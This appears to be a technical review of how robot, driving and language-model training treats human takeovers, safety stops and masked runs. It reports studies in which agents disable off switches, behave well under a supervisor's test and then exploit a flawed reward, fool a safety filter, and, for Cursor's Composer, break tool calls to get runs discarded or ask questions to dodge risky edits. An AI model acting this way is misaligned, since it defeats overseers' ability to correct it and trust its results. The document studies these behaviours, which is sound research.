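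Luo and colleagues showed that the timing of a real person's takeovers can be good enough for a robot to learn from. After six rounds with a human operator, or about 20 minutes, a robot arm could insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in every trial. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth 95% of the time.

RECAP takes a third approach and lets the policy learn from bad actions without repeating them. Amin and colleagues train a model to predict, from the camera images, how many steps remain until the task is complete. They label an action positive if it reduces the predicted number of steps by more than a set threshold, and negative otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in the data.

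Human operators' corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that the operators know what they are doing. Amin and colleagues do not expect these corrections alone to be enough. Taking over disrupts the task, corrections vary in quality, and operators cannot easily correct subtle things such as the robot's overall speed. In their account, takeovers fix large mistakes and help the robot discover new solutions, while its own runs provide the data for refining the details.

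The full method more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On a T-shirt folding task, Amin et al. also trained with a method that gives poor actions very little weight, which comes close to discarding them. On the same data, that method produced a much slower policy.

None of the main experiments shows what the takeovers contributed. Each round of box-assembly data mixed 600 autonomous runs with 360 that included interventions, and the T-shirt data contained no takeovers. In a harder version of the T-shirt task, which required the collar to face up, the robot still reached 97% success by learning from its own successes and failures. Takeovers are therefore not the only way to teach recovery when failures do little harm, as in folding shirts, but a car company cannot collect hundreds of crashes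 for training.

### Takeovers from cars on the road

The most direct public evidence on takeovers from production cars comes from Ren and colleagues. Their 11,162 takeover clips mostly involve navigation, lane changes and avoiding obstacles. They tested three versions of the same driving model in simulation, on 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The deployed model handled 70.9% of the scenes without a collision or an invalid plan. The model handled 75.3% after further training to copy the recorded driving, and 81.6% after training on a corrected version of the same recordings.

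The recordings need correcting because the model learns to predict the car's path over the next six seconds. Three seconds before a takeover, the recorded path consists of three seconds of the car's own mistake followed by three seconds of the driver's correction. A model that copies this path learns to make the mistake and then correct it.

Ren et al. generate alternative paths for each moment in the six seconds before a takeover. Some are the driver's correction moved forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and others are variations on the car's own plans. A second model scores them. It learned which paths are good from normal driving and from drivers' actions after takeovers, and it learned to give lower scores to recorded paths that led into a takeover. If the best alternative scores clearly higher than the recorded path, it replaces that path as the training target. This happened for about 34%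 of the targets in those six seconds.

When Ren and colleagues let the correction start at most half a second earlier, the model succeeded in 75.3% of scenes, hardly better than with direct copying. Success rose to 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and to 81.5% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. Most of the gain therefore came from the option of starting the correction two or more seconds earlier, which is close to the reaction time that Liu and colleagues measured for their robot operator.

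Replacing more of the recorded paths did not help. One version replaced the recorded path whenever an alternative scored even slightly higher, at any time during autonomous driving. It replaced 78% of the targets before takeovers and succeeded 79.4% of the time, against 81.4% for the selective version on the same scenes. Much of what the car did even shortly before a takeover was therefore worth keeping, perhaps because some takeovers were unnecessary.

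Direct copying helped most with left turns across oncoming traffic, where success rose from 43% to 64%. Success fell slightly when another car cut in (from 87% to 85%) and when the car had to pass an obstacle while facing oncoming traffic (from 41% to 39%). The last difference is one scene out of 49, so it shows only that copying did not help there.

The study does not show how much harm the lead-up does, because Ren and colleagues did not train a version that drops the six seconds before each takeover and copies the rest, as Sirius would. The 6.3-point difference between direct copying and the corrected targets could come from removing bad examples, adding good ones, or both. The other vehicles in the simulated scenes also follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so a manoeuvre they would have reacted to can look safer or more dangerous than it is.

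*TakeAD* (2025), another recent paper on driving, relies on takeovers by software. A rule-based expert runs alongside the model in a driving simulator and takes control when, for example, it predicts a collision. The researchers then check the recordings by hand and discard those in which the expert itself crashed, left the route or got stuck. Luo and colleagues' results with weak experts support this kind of discarding, which removes only the bad recoveries.

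Two later projects look for useful training targets in the period before a takeover. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes that nobody recorded the right driving actions for this period, because the expert had not yet taken over. It therefore trains the model on verbal descriptions of the situation before the takeover, and on driving actions only during the takeover. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) goes further and constructs an expert path and speed for each state before the takeover. This is easier with software experts than with human drivers, because a developer can query software experts in any state and they intervene by consistent rules.

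One fleet in three cities cannot show how well takeover training works for other companies, whose systems fail in different ways and whose drivers follow different instructions. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) describes ADAS-TO, a public collection of takeover clips that volunteers recorded in cars with driver assistance. It includes video from the front of the car, vehicle signals and, in one subset, comparable stretches of driving without a takeover. The paper uses the clips to study drivers, but researchers outside the industry could also use them to train one model with the takeovers and another without them.

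### Failed runs of coding agents

A coding agent usually has no safety driver, but its runs often contain both a mistake and a recovery. For example, the agent might edit the wrong file, see an error message and fix the problem. If the final patch still fails the tests and the developer discards the run, the training data also loses those recoveries.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a typical example. The researchers ran a model ten times on each task, kept the 6,548 runs that passed, and masked the loss on commands in those runs that failed because of bad formatting. Training on the result raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, from about 11% to about 20%. Filtering out bad formatting worked well because it had been the model's main problem.

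Discarding failed runs loses more data when the tasks are harder. In the dataset Slinko and colleagues used, 61% of about 25,000 runs had failed. They read 20 runs closely and found that at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones were mistakes. Discarding a failed run therefore loses at least three acceptable steps for each bad one.

An alternative, step rejection fine-tuning, masks the mistakes in a failed run, much as Sirius gives no weight to the steps just before a takeover. The model still learns from the steps that follow the mistakes, including any that correct them.

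Masking beat discarding by 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified (32.2% against 30.9%), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.3. The gain is small, since changing only the random seed in training can shift the score by 1.1 points. A separate comparison that used only failed runs and repeated the training several times is more reassuring. Masking also came out ahead there, by 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.8.

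It is less clear that the model learned to recover from errors. Slinko et al. ran each trained model seven times on every problem. The model trained with masking and the one trained only on successful runs both solved 45.8% of the problems at least once. Masking seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but did not extend the range of problems it could solve. Either better recovery or training on twice as many runs could have this effect.

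Results also differ on whether masking mistakes inside successful runs helps. When Slinko and colleagues also masked these mistakes, the success rate fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), masking mistakes in high-quality runs improved the result by more than 2 points. The way each project identified mistakes may explain the difference. *SWE-Lego* masked only steps that produced an error message, except when the agent caused the error on purpose, such as by reproducing a bug or running the tests. Slinko and colleagues relied on another language model's judgement, and about 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not harmful according to human labels. Because most steps in a successful run are good, such false alarms are likely to remove useful examples.

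Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, take almost the opposite approach and remove the recovery from the record. They use reinforcement learning to train small language models that solve problems by writing and running Python code. When code fails, the model gets up to three attempts to correct it. If one works, the training system replaces the failed code with the corrected code and deletes the error message, so the record shows the model getting the code right the first time. If the correction differs a lot from the original, the system also replaces the reasoning that led to the failed code.

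Xu and colleagues make these replacements because every step in a successful run earns the same reward, so ordinary training reinforces the failed code along with the correction. Their 4-billion-parameter model answered 72.7% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 66.7% for the same training without the replacements. On the 2025 problems, it scored 67.1%, compared with 59.4%.

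Part of this gain has other causes. In the main results, the model could use the same replacement procedure during the test, and without it the scores were 72.1% and 64.6%. Training the comparison model at a lower learning rate also raised its score on the 2025 problems to 63.3%. The improvement on the 2024 problems holds up well under both checks, but the improvement on the 2025 problems shrinks to between one and four points.

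These results do not contradict the robot experiments, because the mistakes have different consequences. Failed Python code on a mathematics problem usually leaves only an error message, so a model that writes correct code more often has less need to recover. A robot arm that has knocked over the ring must continue from where the ring now lies. Coding agents that change files or databases face a similar problem.

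Xu and colleagues also kept some recoveries. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model from an older and weaker family, they made the replacements in only 70% of the runs. They left the other 30% unchanged, errors included, so that the model would not lose its ability to debug its own code.

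## How agents that estimate future reward treat a safety stop

Copying recorded actions is only one way to learn from a log. Many reinforcement learning systems learn values instead. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Suppose an action earns reward r and leads to state s′. The system then moves its estimate for that action towards a target:

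target = r + γ × estimated value of s′

Using one estimate to correct another in this way is called bootstrapping. It lets the system learn from each step without waiting for the episode to finish. It also means that when a safety stop ends an episode at s′, the developer has to decide how to treat the second term, because the log contains no later rewards to check it against.

### Four ways to record a stop

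Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road, worth 6, or turn into an alley, which earns 1 immediately. Half of the time the alley is clear, and the robot reaches a position worth 8. The other half of the time a forklift is working there and an operator stops the robot, at a position that the robot's current estimates put at 5. With γ = 0.9, a clear alley gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. The target after a stop depends on how the developer records it:

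| The stop counts as | Target after a stop | Average value of the alley | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true ending, with nothing to follow | 1 | 4.6 | Main road |
| A truncation, with the future still estimated | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 | 6.85 | Alley |
| An ending with a penalty of 10 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −0.4 | Main road |
| Nothing (the step is missing) | None | 8.2 | Alley |

Truncation gives about the right answer if the robot would have waited for the forklift and driven on, but the penalty is closer if the robot would have hit it.

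Treating a safety stop as a true ending sets the estimated future reward after it to zero. For a robot that expects to earn 5 more points, this is a drop, so the robot can learn to avoid stops. But if a robot loses 1 point per move and has 30 moves left, zero is better than continuing, and it can learn to seek stops.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) applies the distinction between an ending and a truncation to time limits. Developers often restart a simulated robot after a fixed number of steps to expose it to more varied situations. Pardo et al. argue that if the real task has no time limit, the target should still include the estimated value of the last state. Leaving that value out is a common mistake.

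They show the effect on a small grid with two goals, which give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a true ending headed for the nearer goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the goal with the larger reward, even from squares too far away to reach it within an episode. In a harder test, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from bootstrapping at the limit, especially for two simulated robots that often reach it.

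Sometimes the time limit is part of the task. When Pardo and colleagues rewarded the hopping robot over a fixed period and gave it the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen over afterwards, but its reward only covered what happened before the limit.

Pardo et al. recommend bootstrapping after any early cut-off that does not come from the environment, which would cover many safety stops. They add that the method needs reliable value estimates, which are much harder to get for safety stops than for time limits. A time limit can cut an episode off almost anywhere, so the agent often sees in other episodes what follows the same state. If an operator stops the robot every time it meets a forklift, the agent never sees what follows. The estimate of 5 in the alley example would then be the system's starting value or, in a neural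 network, a guess from similar-looking positions.

### Why hide a stop from the learner?

A learner that counts stops as lost reward has an incentive to prevent them. It might avoid places where an operator can intervene, or disable the off switch. Developers may therefore want it to learn as if the stops did not exist.

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. A learner that counts the shutdowns values a trip at 0.5, so it stays inside, although the developers gave the outdoor job a higher reward because it matters more.

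Whether this is a mistake depends on what happens after training. If people will keep rescuing the robot from the rain, 0.5 is accurate and staying inside earns more. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function already describes the task correctly and that the shutdowns are not part of the task. These assumptions are most convincing when interventions happen only during training. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) give the example of a supervisor who keeps a car from driving off the road while it learns but will not be there afterwards.

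In the warehouse, deleting the rainy trips gives the intended answer. Of 1,000 trips, 500 dry ones remain, each worth 1, so the robot goes outside. This works because rain is unrelated to how well the job would have gone, so the dry trips are a fair sample of all trips. But in Armstrong's deletion example, the stop depended on reaching the bad state. The warehouse would have the same problem if the robot often slipped on wet ground, because the dry trips would then overstate what an average trip is worth.

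### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's own solution keeps the interrupted episodes. They call a learner safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it eventually learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Interruptions may bias its decisions early in training, but the bias must vanish over time.

To achieve this, they first change how the log describes a stop. It no longer appears as a bad result of going outside. It appears as a separate action, such as returning indoors, that the operator made the robot take. The learning rule then needs a target that does not depend on who chose that action. Two textbook algorithms differ on exactly this point:

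Q-learning target = r + γ × value of the best action in s′

Sarsa target = r + γ × value of the action the agent actually takes in s′

If an operator forces a poor action in s′, Sarsa lowers its estimate for the step that led there. Q-learning does not, because its target uses the value of the best action in s′, even if the agent takes a different one. Q-learning still updates its estimate for the forced action based on what follows.

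Orseau and Armstrong prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible with a small example in which the discount factor γ is 0.5. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, or enter a second state for a reward of 1 per step, but in the second state an operator may force it to take an action with zero reward. Without interruptions, entering has a value of 2 and staying has a value of 1.8. Once at least half of the attempted interruptions take effect, the value of entering is no more than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to avoid the second state, while Q-learning still values entering at 2. To fix this, Sarsa only has to compute its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

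The guarantee for Q-learning requires coverage, as El Mhamdi and colleagues' theorem does, so the stop button cannot work every time. Orseau and Armstrong let the share of failed stops shrink during training. One schedule they prove sufficient sets this share to c/log t after t steps, for any positive constant c up to 1. With c = 1, about 14% of stops would fail after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. A smaller c reduces the failures proportionally, but few operators would accept an emergency stop that sometimes does nothing.

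The result also depends on how the developer logs shutdowns. If the developer records "went outside, earned nothing" for every shutdown, Q-learning will value the trip at 0.5, just as Sarsa would.

### Which learners avoid changes to their actions

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search directly for high-scoring policies can be safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt address this question with a more general model, the modified-action Markov decision process, in which the policy proposes an action but the environment may receive a different one, for example because an operator intervened or a motor is damaged.

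They show that the agent's response depends on the objective its algorithm optimises. Q-learning and "virtual Sarsa", their version of the repaired Sarsa, both end up with the policy that would be best if nothing ever changed the agent's actions. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call "empirical Sarsa", takes account of changes to future actions but ignores changes to the current one. It can therefore learn to avoid places where an operator intervenes, but it has no incentive to disguise its policy from a supervisor. Algorithms that search for the policy with the highest total reward have an incentive to do both. These include evolution strategies, which try many variations of a policy and favour those that score best.

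Langlois and Everitt tested this with a task that has a flaw in its reward. The agent can work in a simulation, where it gets a reward of 0 for doing the job properly and 1 for exploiting the flaw, or in reality, where the same choices give rewards of 2 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The table also shows the usual result in two other tests, one with an off switch and one with a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward but makes the agent's later actions erratic.

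| Algorithm | Behaviour in the oversight task | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Exploits the flaw openly and gets −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Exploits the flaw openly and gets −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw for 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in the simulation, then exploits the flaw in reality for 3 | Yes | No |

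The highest score came from deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low scores, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is flawed. They also cite a related problem in an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, where an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained safety filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

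How a value learner responds to modified actions depends on whether its target uses the action that the policy would choose next or the one that somebody substituted. Researchers had previously suspected that Q-learning and Sarsa differ because Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction does not predict the behaviour. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, while an off-policy algorithm can learn about one policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ignores modifications, as Q-learning does, and empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy but respond in different ways.

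These results come from small problems in which the agent can store a separate value for every state and action. Even there, virtual Sarsa was somewhat unstable in the off-switch test, and individual runs switched back and forth between strategies.

### The cost of ignoring stops

The whisky test shows that an agent which ignores changes to its actions doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself, for the same reason that it doesn't learn to avoid the off switch. A safety stop usually carries information about danger, and a learner that ignores it may keep heading for the same dangerous place. Q-learning in the oversight task repeatedly triggered the same intervention, which would be tolerable in a real robot only while someone was there to stop it.

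Developers can sometimes treat interventions differently by changing how they log actions. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if the log recorded the action the agent intended, together with what actually happened next, because the agent would then treat the erratic movements as a property of the world. A developer could in principle log the off switch one way and the whisky the other. This works only when the modification depends on what the policy would do in the current state, so it does not cover a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere first.

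Ignoring an interruption can also cause problems after it ends. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated drones whose policies remember earlier observations because their sensors show only part of the traffic. During an override, this memory keeps updating in response to manoeuvres the policy did not choose. The drones then had a higher risk of collision after the policy regained control. The best of three designs that accounted for the interruption had 74% fewer such collisions than the ordinary policy with memory, and it performed no worse when nobody intervened.

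### Penalties and safety filters

The obvious way to teach an agent that a stop meant danger is to penalise the stop. How well this works depends on how much information the stops carry about the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied emergency stops for a simulated lander, which a supervisor triggered when the lander came down too fast near the ground. An agent trained with Luo and colleagues' RLIF, which learns only from penalties for interventions, avoided every stop by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

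If the supervisor stopped the lander whenever it deviated from the ideal action, only the ideal policy would avoid all stops. Real supervisors intervene less often, so many useless policies also avoid stops. Pronovost and colleagues therefore also penalise the new policy for moving too far from an earlier one that already had some idea of the task. They prove that the best policy under this combined objective never causes more interventions than the earlier one. In their experiments, their method improved the policy across a wide range of supervisors, and its advantage over RLIF was greatest when stops were rare or gave little information.

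Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, gave a small drone both a task reward and a safety mechanism. Their safety filter predicts where each command would lead. If the drone might break a limit, the filter replaces the command with the closest safe one. They tested three changes to training:

- filtering the drone's commands during training;
- penalising each correction in proportion to its squared size;
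- resetting the drone only to positions from which the filter can keep it safe.

The simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight and could score at most 250. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking them. "Ordinary" training in the table uses none of the three changes.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
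|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Ordinary, best-scoring penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, correction penalty of 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, correction penalty of 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

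The clearest benefit was safety during training. The final score was less than 4 points higher than with the best ordinary training, a small gain given that scores typically varied by about 14 points between runs. Drones that trained with filtering and safe resets needed only 40% as many steps to exceed a score of 200, but each step with all three changes took about five times as long to compute. Fewer steps would matter more for training on a physical drone, where each step is expensive.

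The most striking result is the collapse to 11.2 and 31.2 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter. A likely reason is that when the filter replaced a command with a safe one, the training data paired the drone's original command with the safe command's result. Reckless commands therefore seemed to lead to good flights, which was true only with the filter on. A larger penalty prevented the collapse because it encouraged the drone to propose safe commands itself. Every version still broke limits without the filter, so a penalty does not make the filter safe to remove.

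The controllers also worked on a real drone after training in simulation. Over five flights each, ordinary training averaged 263.5 out of 375, adding a penalty for breaking limits averaged 311.7, and the best version with all three changes averaged 316.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from penalising unsafe behaviour in some form.

A later theoretical result supports training with a safety filter if the filter stays on afterwards. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filtered policy can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The proof concerns long-run performance, so a developer with a limited training budget may see a different result.

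### When a policy mistakes luck for skill

Some systems take the return, meaning the total reward of an episode, as an input instead of estimating values. A return-conditioned policy such as Decision Transformer trains on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the situation and the reward received in the rest of the episode. To use the policy, the developer sets a high target return, and the policy produces the kind of action that preceded high returns in the data. After each step, the system subtracts the reward just received from the target.

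Asking the policy for a high return has much the same effect as discarding stopped episodes, even if the developer keeps them all. Suppose people will keep shutting down the warehouse robot in the rain, so a trip outside returns 0.5 on average, while sorting boxes returns 0.6. If the developer asks for a return of 1, the policy will go outside every time, because only trips outside have ever returned 1. It would do the same if it rained on 90% of trips and the average return were 0.1, because the request for 1 makes the rainy trips irrelevant even though they are in the data.

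Paster and colleagues found this failure in the gambling game described earlier, where one action always gives a reward of 1. The best return-conditioned policy scored −0.02. Conservative Q-learning, a value-based method, scored a perfect 1.0 because it averaged the wins and losses of each gamble. It also scored higher on 2048, with 0.70 against 0.57. The return-conditioned policy did no better on 2048 with 5 million frames of play than with 5% of them.

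In Armstrong's example, estimating values did worse than imitation because the unlucky episodes were missing from the data. A value learner would also overrate gambling if a developer deleted the losing gambles.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that return-conditioned policies find the best behaviour only when outcomes involve almost no chance or when the requested return matches what the best policy would earn. In the warehouse, requesting 0.6 would work, but a developer would need to know the best policy's return in advance.

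Safety stops also cut episodes short. Unless the developer adds an estimate of the missing rewards, a stopped episode has a low return even if everything before the stop was good. A value learner can still use the good part by bootstrapping, just as Pardo and colleagues' agent combined three-step episodes into longer routes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that return-conditioned imitation may struggle when the best path exists in the data only as pieces of different episodes.

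Russo describes a way of selecting episodes by return that does not favour luck. The developer scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then keeps each episode with a probability equal to its return. Suppose the warehouse robot goes outside in half of 1,000 episodes and shutdowns count. On average, the filter keeps 300 of the 500 indoor episodes, all 250 dry trips and none of the rainy ones. A policy that imitates the kept episodes goes outside 45% of the time, and its average reward rises slightly, from 0.550 to 0.555. Keeping only the episodes with a return of 1 would send the robot outside every time and lower the average to 0.5.

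## Reinforcement learning when flagged runs are masked out

In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour affects which of its runs the developer discards, so the model can learn to get runs discarded. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had this problem with its model Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trained the model on real user sessions. The company turned users' reactions into rewards and could release an updated model as often as every five hours.

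Composer has to write a tool call in a valid format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to emit an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls as negative examples.

A related problem arose without any discarding. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the edit rate falling and changed the reward. This problem was subtler because, unlike a broken call, a clarifying question is sometimes the right choice.

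### Why a masked action can become more common

Jackson and colleagues give no figures for how often Composer broke its calls, but a simple calculation shows why training would have this effect. Suppose the model can either attempt a task (action A) or emit a broken call (action B), with probabilities π(A) and π(B) that sum to 1. Each action has an adjustable score, called a logit, and raising it makes the action more likely.

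After each run, REINFORCE computes the advantage, R − b, where R is the run's reward and b is a baseline, such as an average of past rewards. Leaving out the learning rate, it then changes B's logit by:

- −π(B) × (R − b) if the model attempted the task;
- π(A) × (R − b) if the model emitted a broken call.

If the developer masks broken calls, only the attempts change the logit. Attempts make up a share π(A) of all runs, so the expected change is

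B masked: −π(A)π(B) × (E[R|A] − b)

where E[R|A] is the average reward of an attempt. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and the baseline is 0. If attempts succeed 20% of the time, E[R|A] is −0.6 and B's logit rises by 0.6 × π(A)π(B). If they succeed 80% of the time, it falls by the same amount. Each failed attempt makes attempting less likely, and the lost probability has to go to the broken call.

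If the developer instead keeps broken calls with a reward of −1, they add π(A)π(B) × (−1 − b) to the expected change. The baseline cancels out, leaving

B kept with reward −1: π(A)π(B) × (−1 − E[R|A])

This is never positive, because no attempt can average less than −1. Broken calls therefore become less common on every task except those where attempts always fail, where they stay equally common.

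The two formulas also show that masking an action has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline. A model therefore learns to get its runs masked whenever its expected reward would otherwise be below the baseline. If the baseline is an average over many tasks, the expected rewards on hard tasks fall below it. Cursor does not describe its baseline, but a user's request normally gets only one answer, so the company may have had no other attempts at the same task for comparison.

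Averaging the baseline b over the surviving attempts at the same task removes this incentive. The baseline then equals E[R|A], so the expected change in B's logit is zero, and training pushes the model neither towards broken calls nor away from them.

### Baselines in group-relative training

Many developers train reasoning models and agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. In *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the model answers each question 16 times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer gets the same advantage.

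A developer who masks some runs can compute the average reward before or after removing them. Suppose a group has eight runs, in which two attempts succeed, four attempts fail and two runs end in a broken call. The average over the six attempts is −1/3, so their advantages add up to zero (before dividing by the standard deviation). If the average also includes the broken calls, at −1 each, it is −1/2. The attempts' advantages then add up to 1, which makes attempting more likely and broken calls less likely, even though the masked runs have no direct influence.

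The table shows the expected change in B's logit when 10% of runs end in a broken call, again without dividing by the standard deviation:

| Treatment of broken calls | Attempts succeed 20% of the time | Attempts succeed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, baseline fixed at 0 | +0.054 | −0.054 |
| Masked, baseline from survivors only | 0 | 0 |
| Masked, baseline from all runs | −0.0036 | −0.0144 |
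| Kept with reward −1 | −0.036 | −0.144 |

Including the masked runs in the baseline has π(B) times the effect of penalising them, or a tenth of the effect here. It therefore deters broken calls only weakly while they are rare.

Neither group baseline is enough if the model can detect partway through a run that the run is likely to fail. Suppose half of all runs are on track and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half are off track and succeed 10% of the time. With rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, the average reward over the whole group is 0, but the expected reward for an off-track run is −0.8. Masking a run that breaks a call has about the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, so training encourages the model to abandon off-track runs by breaking a call. If the model did this in every off-track run, the success rate among unmasked runs would rise from 50% to 90%, while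 the success rate over all runs would fall from 50% to 45%.

Including the masked runs in the average does not solve this. Even if every off-track run ended in a broken call counted as −1, the baseline would only fall to −0.1, still far above −0.8. Penalizing the broken call itself by −1 works, because continuing is then slightly better than giving up.

### An experiment with three baselines

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested these choices on a 7-billion-parameter model that answered mathematics questions. Answers were flagged if they exceeded a limit of about 8,000 tokens. These answers had no final result, so they scored zero unless the developers masked them. In one of the project's training runs at this limit, about 40% of answers were too long at the start of training.

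The report splits a model's accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = share of answers that finish × accuracy of the answers that finish

When the baseline is computed only from surviving runs, training improves accuracy among finished answers without accounting for how many answers finish. In the experiment, accuracy among finished answers rose, but more and more answers ran over the limit and overall accuracy fell. The report describes this as apparent reward hacking, meaning that the model improved its training score without getting better at the task.

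With a baseline from all answers, masking gave results between those of the survivors-only baseline and no masking, and overall accuracy rose. Without masking, the model learned to finish more of its answers, but its accuracy on finished answers dropped sharply early on. Some of that drop could be selection bias in the measurement rather than an effect of penalising length, because the finished answers now included harder questions that used to run over the limit.

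All three models were equally accurate when they had 32,000 tokens to answer, enough for nearly every answer to finish. The unmasked model used fewer tokens to reach that accuracy, and its answers could still grow longer and more accurate in later training with a higher limit. The Skywork team therefore chose not to mask.

### Answers that run over the length limit

*DAPO* popularised masking answers cut off by the length limit, under the name "overlong filtering". By default, these unfinished answers received the same −1 reward as wrong ones, which *DAPO* warns could penalise sound reasoning just for being long. Masking them made training more stable and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%.

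The developers also tried a gradual penalty, which starts at 0 for answers of 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. Adding it to a version that already included masking and one other change raised the score from 38% to 41%, and the complete system reached 50%. But masking may not have contributed to that score. Kalomaze's *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* quotes the documentation of verl, the software library used for the project, which states that the best run and most of the others did not use overlong filtering, as this masking is called.

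Later studies suggest that masking helps most when the token limit is tight. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), from Nvidia, compared masking overlong answers with giving them a negative reward at four successive limits. Masking helped noticeably at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers were initially too long. It helped less at 16,000 tokens and made almost no difference at 24,000.

At 32,000 tokens, the penalty worked better than masking. The model trained with it scored 71.4% on the 2024 AIME, against 70.2% with masking, and 48.0% against 45.1% on a recent set of programming problems. The AIME gap could be chance, since each AIME score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The penalised model also gave shorter answers, yet it kept its lead when both models could use 64,000 tokens. Both models started this last stage from a model trained with masking, so the result supports switching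 to a penalty late in training but does not show that a penalty is best throughout.

*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques subtitled "Tricks or Traps?", found a similar pattern. Masking gave substantial benefits at a limit of 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens it led to longer answers, and the answers it removed were mostly unproductive. This suggests that the effect of masking depends on the limit because a tight limit often interrupts good reasoning, while a generous one mostly cuts off unproductive answers. The benefit at 8,000 tokens is uncertain, though, because the Skywork experiment found none at that limit.

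Penalising length can also make answers too short. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both of *DAPO*'s remedies on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model, and neither helped. Masking produced the longest answers, probably because the model wasn't penalised for going over the limit. The gradual penalty produced the shortest answers, which left the model less room to explore.

### Coding agents that run out of time

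Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent developed with the Agentica team, masks runs that reach the maximum amount of text it can process, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute time limit. The developers call this "compact filtering".

One argument for masking runs that time out is that an agent may write a correct patch early, fail to notice, and go on to edit unrelated files. If the tests still pass when time runs out, a reward would reinforce the pointless edits. Masking avoids this, but so would giving unsubmitted patches a reward of zero. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. A second argument is that masking reduces excessive thinking within each step and encourages the agent to spread its work over more steps. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a training run with masking that had no matching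 run without it.

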